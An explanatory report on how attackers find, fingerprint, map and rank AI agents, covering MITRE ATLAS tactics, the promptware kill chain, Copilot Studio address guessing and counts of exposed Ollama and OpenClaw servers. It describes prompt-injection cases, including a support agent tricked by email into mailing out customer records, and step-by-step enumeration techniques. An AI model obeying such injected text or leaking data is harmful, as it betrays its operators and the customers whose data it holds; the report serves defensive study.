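# Reconnaissance against AI agents: how attackers find, identify, map and choose their targets

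## What reconnaissance against AI agents is

Reconnaissance against AI agents means gathering information about an agent, or the systems that support it, to plan an attack. An agent is an application in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions such as searching a database or sending an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents, and some of these agents accept messages from anyone on the internet. Attackers usually misuse agents through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. An attacker who knows which tools an agent has, and whose data it can reach, can tailor the text to that agent.

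Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* defines reconnaissance against AI agents as the systematic discovery, enumeration and mapping of publicly deployed agents and their supporting infrastructure. Most of the methods come from older work on finding web applications, cloud services and APIs. A smaller number are new and exist because of how agents work.

### A support agent and its parts

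A customer-service agent that the security company Zenity built as a test target shows what attackers can find. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) explains that it was inspired by an agent the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code platform for building agents. Zenity's version reads a customer-service inbox and acts on what arrives. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, records the attack on it step by step.

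The model is the language model that reads each email and decides what to do next. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions and runs its control loop. It passes the email to the model, carries out the action the model picks, returns the result and repeats until the job is done. This agent had one tool for sending email and another for fetching records from Salesforce, a customer database. A knowledge source is a set of documents or data that an agent retrieves from when it answers; this agent's was a file listing the owners of customer accounts. The agent identity is the account and permissions under which the agent acts. Zenity's agent could read every customer record in the database, which no customer writing to the inbox could do directly.

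Larger installations often also have a gateway and an MCP server. A gateway is a server that passes requests between users or applications and a model or agent. For example, it can let a website chat and a phone app share one support agent. An MCP server offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools on other servers. If a company leaves either one open to the internet, an attacker can find it without finding the agent it serves.

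### The four steps

Reconnaissance against such a system breaks down into four steps, each of which answers a question.

Discovery means finding out whether an agent exists and where to reach it. In the support case, the researchers looked for service addresses on the target's website, wrote to them, and checked the automatic replies for signs that an agent was managing the inbox.

Fingerprinting means using an agent's observable behaviour to identify the model, harness or platform it runs on. This matters because attack research is specific to particular products. MITRE expects an attacker who has identified a target to look next for published weaknesses in that class of model and for working attack code.

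Capability mapping is finding out what an agent can do, what data it uses, what rules it follows and whose authority it acts under. For the support agent, the useful findings were the account file, the Salesforce tool and the ability to send email to any address.

In target ranking, attackers decide which of the agents they have found are worth the effort, usually by weighing what each agent can reach against how hard it is to influence.

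The steps overlap in practice. A hosted agent's web address may reveal its platform, so discovery and fingerprinting can happen at the same time. An attacker interested in only one company has little to rank.

### Passive and active reconnaissance

Passive reconnaissance gathers information without contacting the target. Companies often embed an agent in a web page, which leaves a link from their site to the agent's platform, and some search engines specialise in indexing such links. Public registries of MCP servers publish the addresses of servers that hold tools. Services such as Shodan scan the internet continuously and let customers search the results. Zenity Labs counts using any of these sources as passive. The scanning services do contact the target's server, but the target's logs don't record the person who later searches the results.

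In active reconnaissance, the attacker contacts the target by scanning network ports, opening a chat or sending a test email. This yields more current and detailed information than passive reconnaissance, but the defender can notice it. Reading a company's website falls between the two, because the company's server receives the visit but the company can hardly tell it from a customer's.

Passive work usually comes first and shortens the active work. OpenAI's Agent Builder, for instance, leaves users to host their agents on their own servers, so there is no central place to look for them. Many builders never change the default names in OpenAI's published starter code, so Zenity Labs used those names to guess likely addresses. The researchers then tested whether a working agent answered, and questioned agents through their chat windows. One agent returned a knowledge file containing personal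 data.

### How agents differ from ordinary web applications

An AI agent will often describe itself in plain language, whereas an attacker learns what an ordinary web application can do by studying its pages, error messages and network traffic. The harness has to describe the agent's tools to the model so that the model can choose among them. That description is in the same text as the user's question, so the model can repeat it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test in which an email to the support inbox returned the names of the agent's knowledge sources. A second, slightly changed email returned a list of its tools, including internal Copilot Studio tools. The attacker needed no special software, but an agent's description of itself can be wrong.

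Agents also take in instructions through many channels. MITRE lists email, shared documents, service-desk tickets and text inside images, and notes that any public application that accepts text could serve. Outsiders may therefore be able to reach an agent that has no public address. In one case in the catalogue, researchers planted instructions in a ticket on a company's public help portal. The instructions took effect when a support engineer inside the company worked on the ticket using Anthropic's Claude, connected through an MCP server. The researchers had not located the agent beforehand. They had searched for companies with a public portal of that kind, where an agent was likely to read what they planted.

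The most serious difference is in permissions. A web application normally shows visitors only what their own accounts allow, but an agent acts under an identity somebody else configured, and MITRE warns that it may reach tools and data its users cannot reach directly. Two agents with the same chat window and model can differ greatly in value to an attacker, who can tell which is more valuable only by mapping their capabilities.

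### How MITRE ATLAS divides the matter

ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims. The July 2026 release lists sixteen tactics in sequence, with Reconnaissance first, Initial Access third and Discovery tenth. MITRE describes Reconnaissance as gathering information, actively or passively, to plan future operations. Discovery is how an attacker gets oriented after getting in, and MITRE calls its objective "post-compromise". The name can mislead newcomers because in everyday security usage, discovering an agent means finding out that it exists, which ATLAS places under Reconnaissance.

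The entries that bear most directly on agents are these:

| ATLAS technique | Tactic | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Scanning | Reconnaissance | Scans for AI services, or emails service addresses and inspects the replies | Realized |
| Code Repositories (added April 2026) | Reconnaissance | Searches public code for a victim's frameworks, agents and tools | Demonstrated |
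| AI Agent Configuration (added April 2026) | Resource Development | Collects configuration files that are publicly accessible | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Discovery | Reads an agent's dashboards or files, or asks the agent | Demonstrated |
| Embedded Knowledge | Discovery | Finds out which data sources the agent can use | Demonstrated |
| Tool Definitions | Discovery | Finds out which tools the agent can call | Demonstrated |
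| Activation Triggers | Discovery | Finds out which events set the agent to work | Demonstrated |
| Call Chains (added March 2026) | Discovery | Traces paths from user input to the execution of code | Demonstrated |

The last four are sub-techniques of Discover AI Agent Configuration. MITRE rates a technique "Realized" if real attackers have used it and "Demonstrated" if researchers have shown that it works on realistic systems. Active Scanning covers AI systems of every kind, so its higher rating doesn't prove that criminals have been emailing inboxes to find agents. Zenity, a company that sells agent security, worked with MITRE on the first fourteen agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, and it also ran the support-agent test.

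In that test the events fit MITRE's order fairly well. The researchers scanned for a suitable inbox, then sent it an email with an injection telling any agent that read it to reply to an address they had chosen. The reply proved that an agent was present, that incoming email activated it, and that it had a tool for sending mail. Further emails revealed the account file and the Salesforce tool. After learning this, the researchers wrote the prompt that made the agent collect the file and all the customer records and mail them out. ATLAS classifies the search for the inbox as Reconnaissance and the four findings about triggers, tools and knowledge as Discovery.

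In another case in the catalogue, Discovery comes before Initial Access. The case involves Claude Code Action, software that runs Anthropic's coding agent inside projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Before sending the agent anything, researchers studied the software's code and worked out which tools it had and which events would start it. They also found that its shell commands could run inside a protective sandbox, while its file-reading tool worked outside one. MITRE labels the work on tools and triggers Discovery.

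The 2026 additions blur the boundary further. Under MITRE's labels, an attacker who downloads a company's published configuration file is doing Resource Development, and one who then reads it to learn what tools the agent has is doing Discovery, without any contact with the victim. MITRE acknowledges this by including, among its countermeasures for Discover AI Agent Configuration, limits on what a company publishes about its agents' tools and workflows. Public chatbots also blur the boundary, because anyone may ask one what it can do, and it is hard to say when a visitor who asks has compromised anything. The tactic names work best as labels for kinds of activity, with their order as a rough guide.

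### Models that put reconnaissance after injection

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, place reconnaissance later. A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of stages, any of which a defender may try to break, and "promptware" is their term for prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. Their chain has seven stages:

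1. initial access, by prompt injection
2. privilege escalation, by jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its trained refusals
3. reconnaissance
4. persistence, in the agent's memory or its data
5. command and control
6. lateral movement to other users or systems
7. actions on the objective

Reconnaissance comes third because here the prompt carries it out. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page without knowing which application will read them. Once in a model's context, the instructions can direct the model to find out which files are available, which other agents it can call on, whether there is a database in which the instructions could survive, and what harmful actions the application allows. The attack's next step depends on what the model finds. In a plain-language essay with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) add that this lets the attack proceed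 on its own without alerting the victim, and that the reconnaissance works only as well as the victim's model can reason about its context.

The evidence for this stage is thin so far. Brodt and colleagues coded thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked reconnaissance as present in only one. It was a research demonstration from August 2024, in which the prompt probed its host application for assets and acted on what it found. One elaborate attack used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user, yet Schneier and colleagues note that it involved no reconnaissance in their sense.

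The attackers in the thirty-five cases without the third stage may still have studied their targets beforehand. Brodt and colleagues explain that the stage is optional because in many attacks the attacker sets the later steps in advance for a particular application. An attacker who can do that already knows the application. The coding covers only what the prompt does once it is running, and leaves out anything the attacker learned earlier by reading documentation or experimenting with a copy. Many of the cases are also demonstrations against well-known products, which researchers can study at leisure, so the sample will contain few attacks on unfamiliar targets.

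Attackers may investigate an agent before or after sending the first malicious message because they start from different positions. An attacker who has picked a company, or a product that many companies use, can investigate first and send a prepared prompt. One who plants instructions across web pages or documents cannot know in advance which agent will read them, and has to leave the investigation to the prompt. In the support-agent case, the attacker combined the two approaches by scanning a little, injecting a prompt that also tested whether an agent was present, asking more questions, and then carrying out the theft. Brodt and colleagues allow that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further, treating the kill chain as an optional operational view and advising analysts against forcing an attack into a sequence.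 Because attackers may discover an agent's tools and permissions either before or after the first malicious message, a control that covers only one of those points will miss discovery at the other.

### Agents as targets and agents as scouts

Reconnaissance against agents differs from reconnaissance by agents. Attackers also use AI to investigate and break into ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in October. ATLAS has an entry for attackers who launch their own agent inside a victim's network. In both cases, the agent is the attacker's tool, and the target may contain no AI. The distinction is less clear for promptware, because the victim's own agent does the scouting, but that agent is a target first and becomes the attacker's tool only after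 the injection succeeds.

### Discoverable does not mean vulnerable

An agent isn't insecure just because strangers can find it. A support inbox, for example, has to be public so that customers can use it. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. In its threat model, *Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002)* rates the remaining risk from attackers who send test messages to find AI-managed accounts as "Low - limited value from discovery alone". It rates the risk from attackers who scan for gateways as medium because some users expose theirs, although by default the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

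A discoverable agent becomes vulnerable when it also lacks authentication, has excessive permissions, or is ready to act on a stranger's instructions. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control interfaces for the same assistant, then named ClawdBot, on the public internet. According to MITRE, some had no authentication enabled, and a misconfigured proxy let outsiders bypass the login. O'Reilly could then read credentials for connected services and, on at least one installation, run commands with full control of the container that held the agent. If logins had kept him out, the same search would have produced little more than a list of addresses.

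## Finding company agents on Microsoft Copilot Studio

Employees can use Copilot Studio to upload files for an agent to consult and connect it to company systems in a few clicks. Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) reported that 50,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio by July 2024. Microsoft hosts the agents at web addresses that follow a common pattern, so anyone who understands the pattern can search for many companies' agents at once. Zenity's *Agentic Recon* describes one such search, which found tens of thousands of agents.

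### Why outsiders could predict the addresses

When someone creates an agent, Copilot Studio also creates a demo web page where people can chat with it. The page's address has three parts that vary: an identifier for the environment (the workspace that holds the agent), a short prefix, and a version of the agent's name. Anyone who can work out all three can reach the page without being sent a link.

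An attacker who knows a company's domain name can locate its default environment, even though environment identifiers are long and look random. Every organisation that uses Microsoft's cloud services has an account called a tenant, and Microsoft automatically creates one default environment for each tenant. That environment's identifier is derived from the tenant's identifier, which anyone can look up in Microsoft's public sign-in metadata using the organisation's domain name. The default environment is also a promising place to look for agents, because all the tenant's users share it, new users automatically receive permission to build there, and nobody can delete it.

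The prefix comes from Power Platform, the Microsoft product family that includes Copilot Studio. Unless builders choose another publisher, Microsoft assigns what they make to a default one and puts that publisher's prefix in front of the name. A prefix can have up to eight variable letters and digits, but the default has only three. Zenity found that builders often keep the default prefix.

The last part is the name the builder typed, with the spaces removed and the capitalization adjusted. Builders tend to name agents after what the agents do and use the same few words, so Zenity could compile a list of likely names.

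*Protect Your Copilots*, a post on the independent security blog Embrace The Red, reports the same weakness from tests in 2024. Its author noticed that two agents in one tenant had the same prefix, and that some older agents had a fixed word in place of the random characters. The author also believed that the product had originally identified agents only by long random codes, which are practically impossible to guess. Readable names are more convenient for builders, but they removed that protection.

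### The arithmetic of a short prefix

A character that can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits has 36 possible values. Three such characters give 36^3 = 46,656 combinations. Eight give 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, which is about 60 million times as many.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100 likely names and can send 100 requests a second. Both figures are invented, because Zenity has not published the length of its list or the speed of its scan. The table shows how long it would take to try every name with every prefix in one company's default environment.

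| Variable characters in the prefix | Possible prefixes | Requests for 100 names | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 2.8 trillion | 282 trillion | About 89,000 years |
| Three | 46,656 | 4.7 million | About 13 hours |
| None (prefix already known) | 1 | 100 | 1 second |

All these times would be longer if the server limited the number of requests from each sender. The search fails if none of the company's agents has a name on the list.

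The last row matters because agents made under the same publisher share a prefix, so an attacker who finds one needs only one request to test each guessed name for the others. A longer random prefix would have stopped blind guessing, but it would not have protected a company's other agents once the address of one became public.

### How the server's replies sorted the guesses

Zenity sent its guesses to the interface that the demonstration pages use. The server replied differently depending on whether the agent did not exist, existed but required a login, or existed and was open to anyone. The researchers could therefore sort their guesses without an account and without messaging any agent. Some login pages have the same flaw, answering some failed attempts with "unknown user" and others with "wrong password", which lets an outsider collect valid usernames.

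Embrace The Red recorded even more detailed replies. A correct guess returned the agent's display name and internal identifier. An unpublished agent produced its own error message. An agent with "secured access", a setting that disables the demonstration page and direct connections, apparently did too. That setting kept strangers from talking to the agent but did not hide it, because the message differed from the one for an agent that did not exist.

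The blog's author then tried the method on Microsoft's own tenant. A script found agents there, but none were published, so the author could not chat with them and went no further. The author reported the issue to Microsoft but did not consider it a serious vulnerability in itself. Still, an agent's name may reveal what the company uses it for, even if outsiders cannot chat with it.

### What Zenity found and what it left out

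One of the open agents exposed a set of business actions, and the researchers obtained a confidential document belonging to a Fortune 500 company from another. Zenity explains that builders often upload a file directly into an agent, which can then retrieve it without checking who is asking. Microsoft states in its documentation that an agent without a login "can only access public information and resources". In practice, uploaded files are an exception, because the agent doesn't have to fetch them from a system that requires a login. Credentials that a builder has stored in an agent's tools can also expose private data. In a post on ten common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that an open agent's actions and knowledge sources might reveal internal information.

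Zenity has not published what share of the agents were open, or what share of the open ones held anything sensitive, and its public statements are hard to combine. In August 2024 Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told Dark Reading that the company had found "tens of thousands" of open Copilot Studio bots, but he described testing which of them would respond as a later step. *Agentic Recon* gives the previous year's result as thousands of public bots that the researchers could explore, and the new result as tens of thousands that existed. *Total Recon*, a conference talk by Zenity researchers Ben Chaim and Efrat (2026), refers to "1000s of Open Agents" in its title. If thousands of the tens of thousands were open, the share could be anything from about 2 percent to about half, but the two figures may not come from the same scan.

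The total is also a poor measure of how many agents did real work. The scan relied on default environments, which employees often use for experiments, so some of the agents it found were probably abandoned trials. Zenity describes many of its findings as risk conditions, not vulnerabilities. When it saw clearly exposed sensitive data, it tried to alert the company, but it could not always work out who owned an agent or whom to contact.

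Zenity has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software that discovers a company's agents and maps their permissions and tools, including a version integrated with Copilot Studio and offered through Microsoft's marketplace. Others can check part of the work using a free scanner that Zenity released alongside Bargury's 2024 talk. The scanner, described in Zenity's *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), can examine a single tenant or the whole internet, so it helps attackers as well as companies checking themselves.

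The method is well supported, since Embrace The Red found the same naming pattern and telltale replies. The counts come only from Zenity. Microsoft confirms the general problem in a post, writing that its security staff repeatedly see agents "exposed without authentication" in real organisations. The post gives no numbers and promotes Microsoft's own security product.

### Traces that embedded agents leave

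Guessing produces millions of failed requests, which a defender could in principle notice. In its second post, Zenity Labs instead described traces that an attacker can collect passively.

The richest source was the code that embeds a Copilot Studio agent's chat window in a company's website. This code contains the address of the agent's page. Specialised search engines index these addresses, and one query returned about 5,000 Copilot Studio demonstration pages. Zenity Labs does not report how many of the pages still worked or how many companies they belonged to.

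These links make guessing easier as well, because the address includes the publisher's prefix. A single embedded agent can reduce the search for others under the same publisher from 46,656 prefixes to one. The links also show which companies have adopted the platform and on which of their sites.

A company that embeds an agent on its public website presumably wants strangers to use it. Guessing names can also find agents that nobody meant to publicise, such as a forgotten test or an internal helper that a builder left open, but only if their names are predictable.

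Attackers can also find agents through ordinary search engines. Zenity Labs points to shared ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which appeared in search results although many people had not thought of them as searchable. Search engines can index an agent's page in the same way, and Embrace The Red adds that copies may survive in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

The guessing method leads only to the default environment, because that is the only environment whose identifier can be derived from a company's tenant. Other identifiers can be found in subdomains (the parts of an internet name that come before the main domain). Each Copilot Studio agent also has an address on a Microsoft programming interface, and the subdomain of that address contains the environment identifier. Zenity Labs used long-established security tools to gather the interface's known subdomains from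 public records, and obtained the identifiers of other environments. Moving an agent out of the default environment therefore does not reliably hide it, although the attacker still has to find its prefix and name.

### The parallel case of OpenAI's Agent Builder

OpenAI launched Agent Builder in October 2025 as part of a set of tools for building and deploying agents (*Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). Builders hosted the chat pages on their own servers, so an attacker trying to find the pages by guessing had no company identifier to start from.

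The default names in OpenAI's starter kits helped Zenity Labs find Agent Builder deployments. Some hosting services, including ones that OpenAI's documentation mentions, automatically create a subdomain from the name of a project's branch (a working copy of its code). Zenity Labs tried the starter kits' branch names on these services, with short additions before or after them.

A page can load without a working agent behind it. OpenAI required builders to register the web domain where their chat window would run, and the researchers could check the registration by sending a request to the agent's backend. The request needed a secret value, but the backend had already sent that value to the browser of anyone who opened the page, so finding the page was enough to make the request.

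Zenity Labs has not published a count of Agent Builder agents, so the size of the problem is unknown. The method also works better for attackers who will accept any victim than for those targeting a particular company, because a branch name copied from a starter kit does not identify its owner.

OpenAI has since scheduled Agent Builder to shut down on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, which dates the announcement to 3 June. ChatKit, the chat window that builders placed on their own sites, remains available. OpenAI advises customers who want to keep their agents as code to move to its Agents SDK, a programming toolkit. Builders who host those agents themselves may keep copying names from example projects, the habit that Zenity Labs exploited, even after Agent Builder shuts down.

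### The restricted lookup service

The first step is to turn a domain name into information about a tenant. One tool for this was an anonymous lookup page from AADInternals, a toolkit for examining Microsoft's identity systems. The page closed permanently in September 2025, with "massive automated request attacks" given as the reason. Its replacement requires a login with a Microsoft work account that has its own domain name.

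Zenity reads too much into the closure when it treats it as a clear signal that reconnaissance against agents is changing how platform providers think about exposure. AADInternals is an outside researcher's project, not a Microsoft service, and its notice does not mention agents. The security company Sprocket Security gives another reason for the closure: by August 2025 Microsoft had disabled the function the lookup mainly depended on, which listed all of a tenant's domains. Both explanations may be true.

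The change makes little difference to someone looking for agents. By May 2026, Microsoft had closed a second way of listing a tenant's domains, but an attacker needs only one of a company's domains, because they all lead to the same tenant identifier. Sprocket Security reports that looking up the identifier from a domain still works without a login, and calls this "a feature not a bug". Sprocket has looked up more than 600 million domains and stored the identifiers it obtained.

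### Login by default

The more important change is to Copilot Studio's default settings. Agents used to be open to the public unless their builders restricted access. New agents now default to "Authenticate with Microsoft", which requires users to sign in with a Microsoft account. Builders can still choose "No authentication", which lets anyone with the link talk to the agent, but Copilot Studio warns them before they publish.

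It is unclear when Microsoft introduced the new default. Zenity says it came after Bargury's talk in August 2024, as part of Microsoft's response. But Embrace The Red found Microsoft login already preselected in its author's tenant during its 2024 tests, and an older version of the documentation, which still calls agents "copilots", also lists it as the default. Microsoft may have introduced the change in stages, with some customers receiving it before the talk.

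Despite the safer default, some agents still don't require a login. According to Microsoft, the older "classic" chatbots require no login by default. For other agents, the default login works only in Teams and other Microsoft 365 applications, so a builder who wants an agent on a website has to choose another setting. One option is to set up a login manually, which takes more work than having none. Embrace The Red describes a builder who got an error message when selecting Microsoft login and switched to no authentication to make the agent work. Microsoft also says that some builders turn login off for testing or consider it optional, and that security teams seldom receive an alert when login is turned off.

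Administrators can overrule builders by blocking open agents through data policies. Microsoft (2025) also announced a trial version of a setting that lets them require a login for every interaction. The setting, which Microsoft still labels a preview, now has four options with confusing names. "No authentication" lets builders choose anything, including open access, while "Allow all supported authentication methods" rules out open access. The setting also applies to existing agents, so a published agent that violates it stops responding until someone corrects its configuration.

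An agent can reveal information even when it requires a login. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* explains that when builders set up the login by hand, the chat window opens a conversation and shows a greeting before the visitor signs in. Builders write the greeting, so it can contain internal information. The strictest option, "Require Microsoft authentication", replaces the greeting with an error. The agent's address remains reachable, and Microsoft does not say whether this error differs from the reply to a wrongly guessed address. In 2024, Embrace The Red received a distinct error code for agents with Microsoft login, which confirmed that the agents existed.

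## Counting exposed model servers and agent gateways

Copilot Studio agents run on Microsoft's servers, but many people and companies run AI software on their own or rented computers. If they set it up carelessly, anyone on the internet can connect to it. Attackers can look up these exposed servers in the records of scanning companies such as Censys, without guessing addresses. Headline counts of exposed servers come from the same records. For OpenClaw alone, counts published in early 2026 range from a few hundred to about half a million.

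### How a private server becomes public

Server software listens for connections on one or more of a computer's network interfaces. The loopback interface carries traffic only between programs on the same computer, so other computers cannot reach a server that listens only there. A server that listens on all interfaces accepts connections from every network the computer belongs to. A home router normally blocks strangers from connecting to such a server, but a rented cloud server often has a public address and no such router in front of it.

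Zenity Labs compared the defaults of four common products:

| Software | What it does | Where it listens by default | Login by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own hardware | Loopback | None built in |
| LiteLLM | Gateway that passes requests to many model providers | All interfaces | Only if the operator sets one up |
| LangServe | Publishes an application built with the LangChain toolkit as a web service | Loopback, unless the operator chooses otherwise | None |
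| OpenClaw | Personal agent with its own gateway | Loopback, but all interfaces in a container | Required |

Changing one setting can expose an Ollama server to the internet. Ollama listens only on loopback by default, but its documentation names an environment variable that changes this. Someone might set it so they can use a model from another computer in the house. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, strangers can then use the model too, because Ollama has no login.

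LiteLLM listens on all network interfaces by default, according to its *CLI Arguments* documentation. Operators set the master key that protects the gateway themselves, according to LiteLLM's *YAML configuration*, and Zenity Labs warns that some choose default or easily guessed keys.

Containers are a less obvious route to exposure. A container packages a program with everything it needs and gives it its own private network. Even the host computer can't reach loopback inside a container, so software in containers usually listens on all of the container's interfaces. The operator then "publishes" a port, which connects the container to the host. Docker, the best-known container software, publishes to all of the host's interfaces by default. LangChain's example LangServe server listens only on loopback, but LangChain's instructions for running a LangServe application in a container include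 publishing its port. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that traffic to a published port passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, so an ordinary rule against incoming connections in the host's firewall can fail to block it.

Sources disagree about which network interfaces OpenClaw listens on by default. *Beyond the Hype*, an early February 2026 report from the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, states that it listens on all of them. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, from about the same time, states that it listens only locally, and OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* gives the same default for ordinary installations. In containers, the default is now all interfaces. Another version of OpenClaw's documentation says the default is loopback in containers too, which made the gateway unreachable through Docker's usual networking, and advises Docker users to make it listen beyond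 loopback. SecurityScorecard may have been describing container installations, but its claim looks wrong for the product in general.

OpenClaw also won't start on anything but loopback until the operator has configured a login. An exposed gateway should therefore show strangers little more than a login page. The login failed to protect some of the January installations because of a misconfigured proxy, a server that relays outside requests. Requests relayed by a proxy on the same computer can look local, and OpenClaw trusts local connections more. According to OpenClaw, the gateway now rejects these relayed requests unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted.

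### What 293 days of scanning found

The largest survey of Ollama hosts is *Silent Brothers*, by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

Most of those hosts were absent most of the time. About 36 percent, or some 63,000, appeared in exactly one observation, while 13 percent appeared more than a hundred times. These roughly 23,000 hosts accounted for 76 percent of all observations, an average of about 240 each. An attacker who wants a server that will still be online next week is effectively limited to this smaller group.

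The total may also count some machines more than once, because scanners generally recognise a host by its network address and home internet providers often reassign addresses. By one classification, 56 percent of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home providers. By another, 32 percent were on residential and telecom networks, the same share as the largest cloud companies held. Between 16 and 19 percent could not be classified.

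A single-day snapshot gives a much smaller number. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70 percent of the hosts in that network ran 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Real servers seldom offer dozens of unrelated services, but honeypots often do, to attract as many attackers as possible. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

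Censys then sent each remaining server two harmless questions about its purpose and its prompt, trying every model the server listed. About 1,500 servers answered at least one. The rest were not necessarily safe, because Censys could not tell a timeout from other failures, and a slow home computer may not reply in time. Still, the number of Ollama servers that a stranger could demonstrably use that day was less than 1% of the 175,000 in the longer study.

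### Why "tool calling" does not mean tools

SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool calling. It described these hosts as able to execute code and reach other software, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Ollama's tool-calling label means that a model can produce a request for a tool in the right format. The tools belong to the harness, which is separate from Ollama. A stranger who connects directly to the Ollama server bypasses the harness, and so doesn't reach any tools the owner has connected. The stranger can describe other tools to the model, but those would run on the stranger's own computer.

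The popularity of a few models could explain much of the 48 percent. Llama and Qwen2 were the two most common model families in the survey, and many of their versions support tool calling. Anyone who downloads one of those versions gets the tool-calling label, even if they only want to chat.

The same problem affects the evidence for private documents. SentinelLABS found servers with both a chat model and an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it. Many agents with knowledge sources use both. But the documents are usually stored in a separate database, and an outsider could query them only if the application in front of that database were also exposed.

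The owners of these servers certainly stand to lose computing time. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with an average uptime of 87 percent. Criminals could use them to write spam or phishing messages without the monitoring that commercial providers apply, while the owners pay for the electricity. A model that supports tool calling is more useful to them because it can run their own agents. To find out whether a server belongs to somebody else's agent, an attacker has to examine the application that uses it.

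### The OpenClaw numbers and where they came from

An attacker learns more from an exposed OpenClaw gateway than from an exposed model server, because the gateway is built to run an agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the gateway as the central control plane. It authenticates connections, starts the agent's runs and passes commands to the process that carries them out on the user's machine. Of 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, 121 concerned the gateway's connection interface, more than any other part.

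The earliest figure comes from Jamieson O'Reilly, who found "hundreds" of control interfaces in a case MITRE dates to 25 January. Six days later, Censys searched for the title of the control panel's web page and counted 21,639 instances, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most required a token, a kind of password, before showing anything further, though headlines about exposed agents rarely mentioned this.

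SecurityScorecard's figures came next and are hard to reconcile. A search by page title found 24,034 instances, and a search for the product's browser icon found 40,214, the number most news reports repeated. The report's summary gives 42,900 unique addresses, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 28,663. The report also reduces the "40,000+" icon matches to 4,574 unique addresses after removing duplicates. It links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, which is more than it found in total. Infosecurity Magazine put that number at 549. The company's online dashboard refreshed every fifteen minutes, so some of these numbers probably come from different moments, but timing alone cannot explain the hundredfold difference between 53,300 and 549.

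The figure jumped again on 12 February. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) described 135,000 as a sharp rise from counts reported the same day. A change in what was being counted seems more likely than so many new installations within hours.

The highest figure comes from one remark by Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who checked Censys during an interview with the news site VentureBeat. According to the conversation quoted by Claw Times, Maor had seen 230,000 instances the week before and now saw "almost half a million". nextcoreenews (2026), which reposted VentureBeat's table of figures, dates the check to 24 March. The quoted remarks do not include the query, so it is unclear from them whether it returned live gateways, old records or several entries for the same machine.

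One week later CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, searched the same database and found 63,070. The security blog's published query counted only hosts that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and had scanned within about a day. It covered four ports, so it missed gateways that their owners had moved to others. In the Ollama snapshot, more than a quarter of the servers were not on the usual port. The two OpenClaw counts came from the same database a week apart, so the eightfold difference between them is probably due to the queries.

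CyberDesserts makes a similar mistake in the other direction when it compares its own count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53 percent in six weeks. Exposure may have fallen, but this comparison can't establish that, because the two organisations used different scanners and different rules for recognising the software. SecurityScorecard's own totals also varied by more than the supposed drop within a few days.

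VentureBeat's table could also mislead readers because it lists different kinds of count together. It puts Maor's half million next to the 30,000 instances that the security company Bitsight counted between 27 January and 8 February, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Below these, it lists 15,200 instances that an attacker could take over through a known flaw. A reader might divide that number by Maor's half million and conclude that 3 percent of exposed agents were open to takeover. SecurityScorecard, which supplied the 15,200, divided it by its own total of 42,900 and got 35 percent.

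Not all of those 15,200 were open to attack either. SecurityScorecard judged the age of many installations by the product name on their control panels, since the product's final name change and the security fixes both came on 29 January. One of the most severe flaws works only if the agent's user clicks a malicious link. It also affects gateways that listen only on loopback, so a scan for exposed gateways misses some of the people at risk.

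### Growth of 63 percent in nine months

Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reported in October that Censys had found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products as of July. That was up 63 percent from about 164,000 in October 2025. The most common product was n8n, which connects AI agents to other applications and services, with nearly 114,000 deployments. About 77,000 of those ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Censys also found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels, fewer than CyberDesserts had found in March. Sabin notes that the findings do not show whether attackers could exploit the systems.

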